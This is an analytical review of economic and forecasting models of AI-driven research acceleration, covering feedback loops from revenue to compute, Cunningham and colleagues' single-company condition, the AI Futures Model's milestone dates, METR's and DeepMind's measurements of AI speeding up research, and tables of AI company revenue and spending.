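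With an elasticity of 0.3, the ratio has to grow 70% as fast as AI labour, in logarithmic terms. Better chips have recently increased computing power 2.5-fold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have increased efficiency threefold a year. Together, these multiply AI labour about 7.5-fold a year. At that pace, AI starting from 13% of tasks would have to do 38% after one year, 71% after two and 91% after three.

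Past automation was much slower. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that the share of tasks automated in US private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to identify the automated tasks, a step they call heroic. On their estimates, the ratio of automated to human tasks grew by about 3% a year, and AI would have to raise it nearly 50 times as fast. The comparison is rough because the two calculations define tasks differently, but the gap is too large for such details to close.

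The same history is a reason not to take the 13% threshold at face value, since machines took over far more than 13% of tasks without causing an explosion. Davidson and colleagues can reply that a combine harvester does one job, while more chips and better software supply general labour that can also do research. This is reasonable for AI research, but less so for goods production, where many tasks still require somebody to be present.

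Jones and Tonetti build their own model with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. It also contains the economic loop, since a fixed share of output pays for research, and automation speeds up as ideas accumulate. Growth still accelerates slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

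Jones and Tonetti also calculate the gain from unlimited productivity in a fixed set of tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by 2% at most under their preferred assumptions. Doing the same for cognitive work worth a third of output would add less than 20%. Both calculations leave out whatever the additional software or cognitive work would contribute to research, so they conflict less directly with the six-year simulation than they seem to. But they show that little extra output would be available to pay for more chips, which makes the economic loop weaker than the condition implies.

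Both sides expect an explosion if AI eventually does everything. They disagree mainly about the last tasks to be automated and how soon AI will reach them. In a separate paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that the vast majority of bottlenecks must be removed before growth accelerates. The historical calibration supports his view for the economy as a whole, but it assumes that AI will improve at the pace of earlier machines. Davidson and colleagues' argument requires much faster improvement, and their model doesn't determine whether AI will improve that fast.

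The outcome is very sensitive to even a small share of tasks that machines can't do. If 5% of tasks always required people and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.3, unlimited machines on the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

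## A model that can be read at the scale of one AI company

Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth describes a whole economy, but a few AI companies decide how much AI revenue goes into new chips. Cunningham and colleagues adapted the condition so that it also applies to a single firm, with revenue as its output. They consider it self-evident that the feedback is already happening at that scale. They look for the point where AI progress would keep speeding up even if every outside input, such as the number of human researchers, stopped growing.

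### Three paths back to better AI

In this model, algorithms, training compute and data determine how capable AI is, and capability determines output. Output pays for data and for three kinds of compute: training compute, experimental compute, and inference compute, which here means chips that run AI systems doing research. Each link has an elasticity:

- *a*, *t* and *d* are the percentage rises in capability from 1% better algorithms, 1% more training compute and 1% more data.
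- *y* is the percentage rise in output from 1% more capability.
- *q*, *x* and *k* are the percentage rises in the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more capability, 1% more experimental compute and 1% more inference compute.

As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress speeds up without outside help if

*qa*/β + *y*(*t* + *d*) + *ya*(*x* + *k*)/β > 1

which is a special case of the general theorem that Davidson and colleagues proved for innovation networks.

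The research term, *qa*/β, is the research loop, which runs from better algorithms to more capable AI and back without any sales.

The training term, *y*(*t* + *d*), represents the feedback from revenue to training. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which the company spends on compute and data to train a better model. β doesn't appear in this term because the feedback doesn't pass through algorithms. If *y*(*t* + *d*) exceeded 1, progress would accelerate even without new ideas. The three-term formula applies only when *y*(*t* + *d*) is below 1. The company may get some of the data free through its sales. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes how better models attract more use, which generates feedback data that improves them further.

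The experiment term, *ya*(*x* + *k*)/β, represents a feedback loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, which raises revenue. The revenue buys chips for experiments and for AI researchers, and these produce better algorithms. The term is zero if customers won't pay more for better AI or if extra research compute doesn't improve algorithms.

The balance between the terms depends on whether good algorithms work at any scale. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which they don't:

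capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. Once *A* is larger than *T*, capability is *T*², and further algorithmic progress adds nothing until somebody pays for more training compute. The elasticity *a* is then zero, so the research and experiment terms vanish, leaving only the training term. Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp cutoff. Companies may also have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs. If so, a company short of chips could look for algorithms that suit smaller ones.

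### Reinvestment and borrowing

The formula assumes that compute and data accumulate in proportion to output, so a company with 1% more revenue buys 1% more of each every year. Any constant rate of reinvestment satisfies this assumption.

The loop strength changes only if the reinvested share changes as the company grows. If shareholders start to demand dividends, so that 1% more revenue raises purchases by only 0.8%, the training and experiment terms both shrink by a fifth. If lenders instead become more generous as the company grows, so that 1% more revenue raises purchases by 1.2%, both terms grow by a fifth.

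A single large loan buys chips immediately and so brings forecast dates forward, but it doesn't change any elasticity, and the repayments later reduce the money available for chips. Money that investors provide regardless of how good the AI becomes is exogenous spending and doesn't belong in the loop. To account for investors who do respond to progress, Cunningham and colleagues let *Y* stand for a company's whole budget. That fits today's AI companies, but it makes *y* depend on investors' confidence, which can change much faster than customers' habits.

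*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also models a single AI company, but it leaves out the economic loop, since the company's compute quadruples every year regardless of revenue. Half of that compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time, a trade-off missing from Cunningham and colleagues' formula, in which revenue depends only on capability. A real company that wins many new customers may have less compute for research until more chips arrive, which would make the economic terms weaker at first than the formula implies.

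### What the published calibration covers

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers only on the research term, which they split into the product of three quantities.

The return to research is about 1, as in the worked forecast, but this estimate may already be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithms are not improving as fast, the return is below 1.

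Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in training compute. The index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of effective compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling.

They have almost no evidence for the remaining quantity, the percentage rise in research productivity from one more index point, so they calculate how large it must be for the research term to exceed 1. With the other two values at 1 and 6.5, each point must make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

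Time horizons help show how large that requirement is. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five index points correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon. One point then corresponds to an increase of about 15% in the time horizon, so research productivity would have to grow about as fast as the time horizon.

Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, while 15% per point would have meant roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain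 per point to rise as AI takes on more of the work. In a 2026 note for METR, two of them describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft.

### How much revenue would have to add

As an illustration that isn't in the paper, multiplying 1 by 0.09 and by 6.5 gives the research loop a strength of about 0.6. The training and experiment terms would then have to add about 0.4 for progress to speed up on its own. No published estimate shows whether they do.

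The required response of revenue can be estimated using *e* from the worked forecast, which is the percentage rise in revenue from 1% more effective compute. In this model, *y* × *t* and *y* × *a* both equal *e*, because algorithms and training compute affect capability equally. Cunningham and colleagues also show that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, the elasticity of research effort to each input equals that input's share of the budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If that share holds for research as a whole, compute makes up the other two thirds. Leaving data aside, the two economic terms then add up to *e* × (1 + 2/3), so *e* would have to be about 0.25 to supply the missing 0.4.

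That is lower than the worked forecast's estimates from OpenAI's revenue growth, which were 0.45 if better AI caused all of the growth and 0.33 if it caused three quarters. With these figures, the loops would together exceed 1. But the fourfold gain was in staff productivity, and labour is only one input to research. If labour counts for a third, making it four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold. The table shows the effect of this adjustment, using unrounded figures.

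| Gain since February 2025 | Gain per index point | Research loop | Needed from revenue | Value of *e* required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort 4× | 9% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Research effort 2× | 4.4% | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Researchers' output 4× | 2.9% | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Researchers' output 2× | 1.5% | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output. The calculation is based on Anthropic's contributors merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. It assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Naam thinks the research loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2, close to the last two rows. Those rows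 seem more realistic than the first, and in them the revenue response would have to be stronger than either estimate from OpenAI's growth.

Newer evidence points to a stronger research loop. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a November 2026 METR report that found Anthropic's scores on a similar index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI's work on research. This evidence doesn't show whether the loop has passed the threshold of 1. A loop of strength *s* below 1 eventually multiplies growth from outside inputs by 1/(1 − *s*), so a strength of about 0.5 is enough to nearly double it, but a loop that had just passed 1 could look the same in its first year.

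According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, a doubling meets the 15% threshold if the newer model scores less than about five index points above Mythos 5. But these answers came from informal polls and interviews, and again describe people's own work rather than the whole research process.

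### The missing measurements

The economic terms depend on five elasticities that the research term doesn't need in its basic form.

| Elasticity | Existing evidence | What AI companies could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Output to capability (*y*) | Revenue totals, but little that separates the effect of better AI | Revenue over time, and how the cost of raising money changes as models improve |
| Capability to training compute (*t*) | About 6.5 on Epoch AI's index | Training compute of models released since 2024 |
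| Capability to data (*d*) | Hardly any figures even for spending | Data budgets |
| Algorithmic progress to experimental compute (*x*) | Estimates of how much research compute goes to experiments | Spending on experiments as a share of all research spending |
| Algorithmic progress to inference compute (*k*) | No spending shares, and a few tests of AI agents | Spending on AI agents in each area of research |

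Only *t* has a usable value. The value of *y* depends on whose output *Y* measures. If *Y* is GDP, the response so far looks very small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI capabilities to keep growing explosively but still consider 4–5% annual growth a more reasonable baseline than 10% for the next 10 to 15 years.

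If *Y* is revenue, the response looks much larger. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the leading companies' combined revenue has grown faster each year since 2024. But a company's revenue depends partly on its lead over the others, so it gains much less from a better model if its competitors improve too. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* models this by making profitability depend on a company's advantage over its competitors. *Power Couple?* (2026), a model of AI growth and energy investment, also finds that competition can weaken the response of revenue to capability. An elasticity measured on the fastest-growing company would therefore be too high for the industry.

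Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, asks whether demand for computation will grow fast enough to offset its falling cost. If the price of using a model halves and customers use less than twice as much, revenue falls even if they are getting more from AI. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), compute keeps growing only if revenue keeps pace, and the paper calls for more research on how revenue scales with spending on compute.

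The effect of experimental compute is hard to measure because companies have usually bought chips and hired researchers at the same time. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study how easily labour can replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider the results inconclusive. The best test would give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, but it would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

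Inference compute may add less than its share of spending suggests. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made almost no further progress once spending on a run reached a few thousand dollars. Human experts cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, but their returns fell much more slowly. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that this happens because agents tend either to do a task more cheaply than people or to fail at it altogether, so extra spending soon achieves little. If so, *k* falls as spending rises, and revenue that pays for more AI researchers adds little to the feedback loop.

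Companies are nevertheless spending more on coding agents. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of them rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. That would be $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. The increase shows that OpenAI expects a return on this spending, but not how large the return is.

Some of the missing figures already exist inside the companies. Anthropic gave METR data on its training compute, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents over time, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to the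 elasticities in the economic terms, so outside forecasters may not have access to those elasticities for some time.

### Why the economic terms act more slowly

Cunningham and colleagues left the economic terms out of their calibration partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the larger feedback loops to be slower. Researchers can use a better training method in their next experiment within days. Revenue takes longer to lead to more compute, because customers have to adopt the new model and pay for it, and somebody then has to build and power a data centre before the company can train on it. Each stage can also meet resistance, and they cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026. They add that if progress still depends on more compute, even minor obstacles to selling new models would slow both revenue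 and further scaling.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the loops that don't depend on superintelligence may take five to 20 years instead of a few months. A single AI company can move faster than that by renting existing chips.

The three-term condition doesn't include how long each loop takes, so slow and fast loops count equally. Suppose the research term is 0.6, the economic terms add 0.5, and revenue takes two years to become working chips. The total is 1.1, so progress will eventually speed up on its own. For the first two years, however, the new revenue adds no working chips, and the company progresses as if the total were 0.6. Leaving out the economic terms would therefore have little effect on a forecast of the next two or three years, but a forecast for 2035 would need to include them.

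### Gains that customers pay for

Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version of the model that replaces the single measure of AI capability with two. Narrow capability is skill at improving algorithms, and broad capability is skill at the work that raises output. The research loop needs only narrow capability. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer.

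Algorithmic progress can accelerate without broad capability accelerating too if each further improvement helps customers less than the last. Suppose the feedback on algorithms adds up to 1.1, just above the threshold, but every 1% gain in efficiency weakens the effect of efficiency on broad capability by 0.2%. The total for broad capability is then only 0.9, so its growth slows while algorithmic progress keeps accelerating. A shortage of training data for everyday work could cause these diminishing returns.

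The paper keeps this version separate from the one with revenue, and combining them changes the arithmetic. In the three-term formula, a research term of 0.6 and a training term of 0.5 can be added to exceed 1 because better algorithms raise revenue and revenue improves algorithms. If better algorithms raised only narrow capability, they would bring in no extra revenue. The experiment term would vanish, and one of the other two would have to exceed 1 by itself, which neither does. The illustration in which revenue supplies the missing 0.4 therefore works only if the algorithms that AI discovers also improve the products that companies sell.

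Narrow and broad capabilities probably overlap to some extent at present, since coding is useful in AI research and customers also buy it. Cunningham and colleagues concede that dividing the two cleanly is a strong simplification. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to either kind. The index implies that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of about four hours at 80% success. Naam compares this with OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, where its models reached 80% success only on tasks of about 15 minutes. The tasks differ, so the 16-fold gap isn't a clean measurement, but it suggests that a point on the index can reflect much less ability in a research lab than on a test.

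A narrow acceleration could also turn into a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that, while trying to raise its benchmark scores, discovers how to learn from far less data and to keep learning after its release. Such a system could learn many kinds of paid work, and revenue would then start to rise along with research progress.

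## The AI Futures Model, in which AI speeds up research

The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model is built around the research loop and follows one leading AI company as AI takes over its coding, then the rest of its research, and finally most other cognitive work. The company needs more and more chips over time, but its revenue doesn't affect how many it gets.

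### How coding and judgement improve algorithms

The model repeats five steps:

1. Coding: as effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. Plenty of work on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another, and extra coders get in each other's way, so four times the coding labour only doubles coding speed.
2. Experiments: coding speed and experimental compute together determine how many experiments the company gets through. Ten times the compute counts as only about 4.5 times as much.
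3. Research taste: this is the judgement to choose research directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. The best human researchers have 3.7 times the taste of the median one. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers it outperforms.
4. Research effort: the model multiplies experiments by taste to get research effort, *R*.
5. Algorithms: research effort raises algorithmic efficiency through the research equation given earlier, with λ at 1. Effective compute rises as a result, which feeds back into coding and taste.

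With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, β is about 0.32, so 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 3.2% more efficient. Because of diminishing returns in the first two steps, doubling both coders and experimental compute raises research effort by only 41% to 57%, which eventually makes algorithms three to four times as efficient. That is a return to research of 1.6 to 2.1, compared with 1 in the worked forecast.

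The modellers are very unsure how much a shortage of chips would hold research back. Their 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research, with no extra chips for experiments, runs from a factor of 2 to a factor of 201. At the low end, fully automating coding achieves little until the company gets more chips.

Once AI does all the coding, research taste matters most, because better taste gets more out of each experiment. In the December version, AI's taste is proportional to effective compute to the power of 0.25, so a tenfold increase in compute makes taste about 1.8 times as good. Better taste can keep research accelerating by itself only if that exponent is larger than β. With Lifland's medians, the exponent is smaller than β, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. The exponent is larger than β in 38% of the model's runs, which use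 randomly drawn settings.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) presents the August 2026 revisions by Lifland and his co-authors Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead. Lifland had raised his estimates after early results from a test of research taste. If everything else stays at the December medians, his new figures raise the exponent only to about 0.29, still below β, whereas Halstead's imply about 0.36 and Kokotajlo's about 0.38. Whether research in the model can keep accelerating without more chips therefore depends on modest differences in the estimates of taste.

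*TasteVal* (2026), which measures AI systems' experimental judgement, or taste, against that of human experts, also finds that takeoff speed in this model is highly sensitive to taste. Better taste produces more progress from each unit of experimental compute, a gain that Cunningham and colleagues left out of their estimate of 9% per index point. Including it makes the research loop stronger, but the calculation assumes that taste improves as quickly in a real AI company as on the test.

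### Fixed paths for chips and staff

Spending is exogenous in this model. The modellers set the leading company's compute and human workforce for each year in advance, and divide the compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and AI coders. They assume growth in compute and staff will slow because chip production, investment, energy and recruitment have limits. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) repeat that they expect slower growth in training compute and staff, and therefore slower progress before counting AI's help with research.

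Neither AI revenue nor anything AI builds changes these paths. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

The modellers concentrate on software partly because it contributes most of the progress towards AI that can do almost everything in most of their simulations. Lifland adds that automating hardware research and production takes longer than automating software research, but he concedes that even a year might be enough for hardware to make a substantial difference. Halstead said the team kept the division of compute fixed because it had limited time and expected other improvements to affect the results more.

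They then correct for the omission by hand. In December, Lifland raised the chance of getting from full coding automation to superintelligence within three years from the model's 43% to 60%, partly because of hardware and general economic automation. Superintelligence here means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In August, Halstead capped the length of takeoff in each run at two, five or ten years, or left it unlimited, with equal probability. He thought modelling faster chip production would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. These adjustments replace part of the economic loop, but they don't depend on whether anyone makes enough money to pay for the chips.

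The modellers added revenue to the model in August to help estimate when AI will automate coding. They fit the leading AI developer's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then guess how much such a company will earn when coding is fully automated. In the model, better AI brings in more revenue, but that revenue doesn't increase spending on compute or algorithms.

According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 index points. The index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of effective compute, so 15 points correspond to a tenfold increase in effective compute. This implies that the elasticity of revenue with respect to effective compute is 1, twice the level at which growth in the worked forecast no longer settled at a steady rate.

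It would be a mistake to use an elasticity of 1 in a forecast. The update points out that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute serves customers, and it expects revenue growth to slow. Even so, if better AI caused half of the revenue growth in logarithmic terms, the elasticity would be 0.5, exactly at the threshold. On this evidence, the link from revenue to chips, which the model omits, could be strong.

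### How much the compute path matters

Comparing this model with the group's earlier one, from *AI 2027*, gives some idea of what the compute path contributes. With median settings, the old model predicted a "superhuman coder" in January 2027, and the new one predicts it in December 2031. Lifland attributes about one year of the difference to slower assumed growth in compute and staff, and another to adding experimental compute as an input. The largest change, about two years, came from reducing AI's assumed effect on research before it can do all the coding.

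The compute path has a larger effect after that point. A reader changed a setting for how quickly coding ability improves and found that the time from automated coding to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the modellers then delayed automated coding to about 2040 in two ways and got a takeoff of four years and two months both times. He attributed this mainly to the company's stock of chips growing more slowly by then. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, which has no research loop, slower compute growth delays one time-horizon milestone from 2029 to 2033.

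Under the model's equations, more chips would speed up research considerably even if coding labour were unlimited. If the company doubled its compute for both training and experiments, then with the December medians the extra experiments would raise research effort by 57% and the newly trained AI's better research taste would raise it by a further 19%. Research would go almost 1.9 times as fast once that AI was trained. If revenue could buy those chips at once, the economic loop would be powerful even in a company whose researchers were all AI systems.

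Halstead noted in August that the compute path had not changed since December 2025, although he had since become more optimistic about capital expenditure. A higher path would make the model's dates earlier.

### The dates, up to November 2026

The forecasts use three main milestones. An Automated Coder is good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, the company would rather rely entirely on AI than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The model links research ability to this last milestone only very roughly.

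| Forecast made | Whose forecast | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder | median mid-2032 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | median 2030 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
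| November 2026 | all the authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | all the authors | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date about a year and a half earlier. By August the main method was to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up was twofold, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20-fold. The part above 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028.

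METR's report on Anthropic prompted the November revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from the report that AI has made progress at the company 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index is 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. This puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speedup this large less than a 4% chance by November.

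| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software alone can sustain an explosion | sometime in 2027 |
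| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | median February 2027 |

The methods aren't very independent, since several rely on METR's report or on what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. The February date also comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model. Lifland and colleagues couldn't establish why the original forecast was so far off, and runs that happen to match one observation may still be wrong about what happens next. The dates get later when Lifland and colleagues also require the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May.

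All these forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In none of the methods does higher AI revenue lead to more chips.

### What sped up at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including results from models the company had not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers anything from 1.3 to three times the earlier pace plausible, so the 1.9 is a rough estimate. The index mostly reflects tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz notes that, from public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

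METR's finding that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause is good evidence for the research loop, but money and chips may still have contributed. Training compute growing at its old rate could have driven much of the progress both before and after October 2025. Anthropic also needs chips to run its AI assistants. Infobae reports that METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, though METR has little confidence in that conclusion.

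Google DeepMind, however, found no significant overall acceleration of its research from AI, even though AI wrote more than 75% of its production code. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article from a Russian technology site, describes the findings, which come from DeepMind's October 2026 report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. Coding agents handled only 11.9% of proposed code changes by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April. People were also still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

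DeepMind's index of Gemini's progress, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. Growth was 30% faster, which matches the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment.

The two findings are compatible, because Anthropic may have benefited more from AI assistance and DeepMind more from additional chips. DeepMind's conclusion also rests partly on a survey of only 12 senior staff, and a 30% speed-up would be hard to detect in a few months of data.

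Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led DeepMind since August, sounded more confident in a Financial Times interview in late November. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he said development was faster because AI was helping to build new models. New Gemini models had come out since the October report, so the earlier measurement may be out of date, but neither he nor DeepMind has published a newer one.

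Even if compute explains Argon's score, AI revenue didn't necessarily pay for that compute. DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from older businesses such as search advertising, so it can buy chips based on what it expects AI to earn. DeepMind's account is therefore better evidence that spending matters than that AI revenue feeds back into spending.

### If AI automates research before new chips arrive

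The November dates leave little time for the economic loop. If a company used its November 2026 revenue to start building a gigawatt-scale data centre, and construction took two years, the chips would start running in November 2028. By then, a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably have existed for at least ten months, according to the AI Futures Project's forecast.

Epoch AI gives a lead time of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion data centre and about two years for a significant upgrade to a chip factory. The whole takeoff could be shorter than either of these. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites the AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.5 years from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI at full speed. A forecaster who accepts these figures can treat the supply of chips through 2027 as fixed.

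A single company has more freedom, because it can rent chips from others or move its own from serving customers to research. Moving its own chips reduces the revenue it can earn, so sales and research may compete for the same chips for a year or so. Investors would have to believe that faster research was worth the lost sales.

But the chips available in 2027 result from the economic loop, because companies ordered them using earlier revenue and money from investors who expected much more revenue. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it expects AI that can design its successor if there is "enough compute".

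The prospect of automated research may already be funding some of the chips that would make it possible. Sina Finance's *Google DeepMind executive* (2026) reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, described the industry's record capital expenditure as essentially a bet on AI that improves itself. AI revenue doesn't yet cover that expenditure. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) puts Alphabet's spending on AI infrastructure and related projects at about $205 billion in 2026.

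This reply convincingly explains how the industry got here. If AI had earned little and shown little promise since 2023, the leading companies would have far fewer chips, and automated research would be further away. But adding the loop explicitly would do little to improve a forecast for 2027, because the forecast's compute path already includes the chips on order. Adding revenue growth on top would repeat the double counting in the worked forecast.

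The longer automated research takes to arrive, the weaker the case for leaving out the feedback from revenue to compute. Revenue from 2026 and 2027 will affect how many chips exist in 2029, but a compute path set in December 2025 won't change with that revenue. In August, Halstead still saw a 20% chance that even the Automated Coder would arrive after January 2035. With a two-year lag between revenue and new chips, that would allow time for four rounds of feedback.

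## Revenue, investment and chip purchases since 2023

The models described so far depend on assumptions about what AI companies earn and spend. In September 2025, *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025) called the public revenue data for most of these companies terrible. Much better data appeared in 2026. OpenAI's audited accounts leaked in June, and Anthropic published a prospectus (S-1) before it sold shares to the public in November.

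All figures in the table are in billions of dollars.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: revenue | – | 3.7 | 13.1 | 50 a year in November |
| OpenAI: compute | – | about 6 | 16 | 50 planned |
| OpenAI: outside funding | – | – | 62 in total by September | 122 more in March |
| Anthropic: revenue | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 33.2 to September |
| Anthropic: compute | – | 2.4 | 7.3 | 18.8 to September |
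| Anthropic: outside funding | – | – | 30 in total by September | 141 in total by June |
| Five cloud companies: capital expenditure | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 forecast |

Zitron (2026) first reported OpenAI's accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and Garfinkle (2026) gives the revenue in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*. The compute figures for 2025 and 2026 come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which cites media reports and testimony by OpenAI's president. The 2024 figure is a rough inference from Epoch AI's statement that Anthropic's cloud bill was a little over 40% of OpenAI's.

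Anthropic's figures for 2025, and their growth from 2024, come from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Its 2026 figures come from CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Both articles draw on the company's prospectus. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, mostly from company filings. AI companies rent many of their chips from these five, so adding the compute rows to the last row would count those chips twice.

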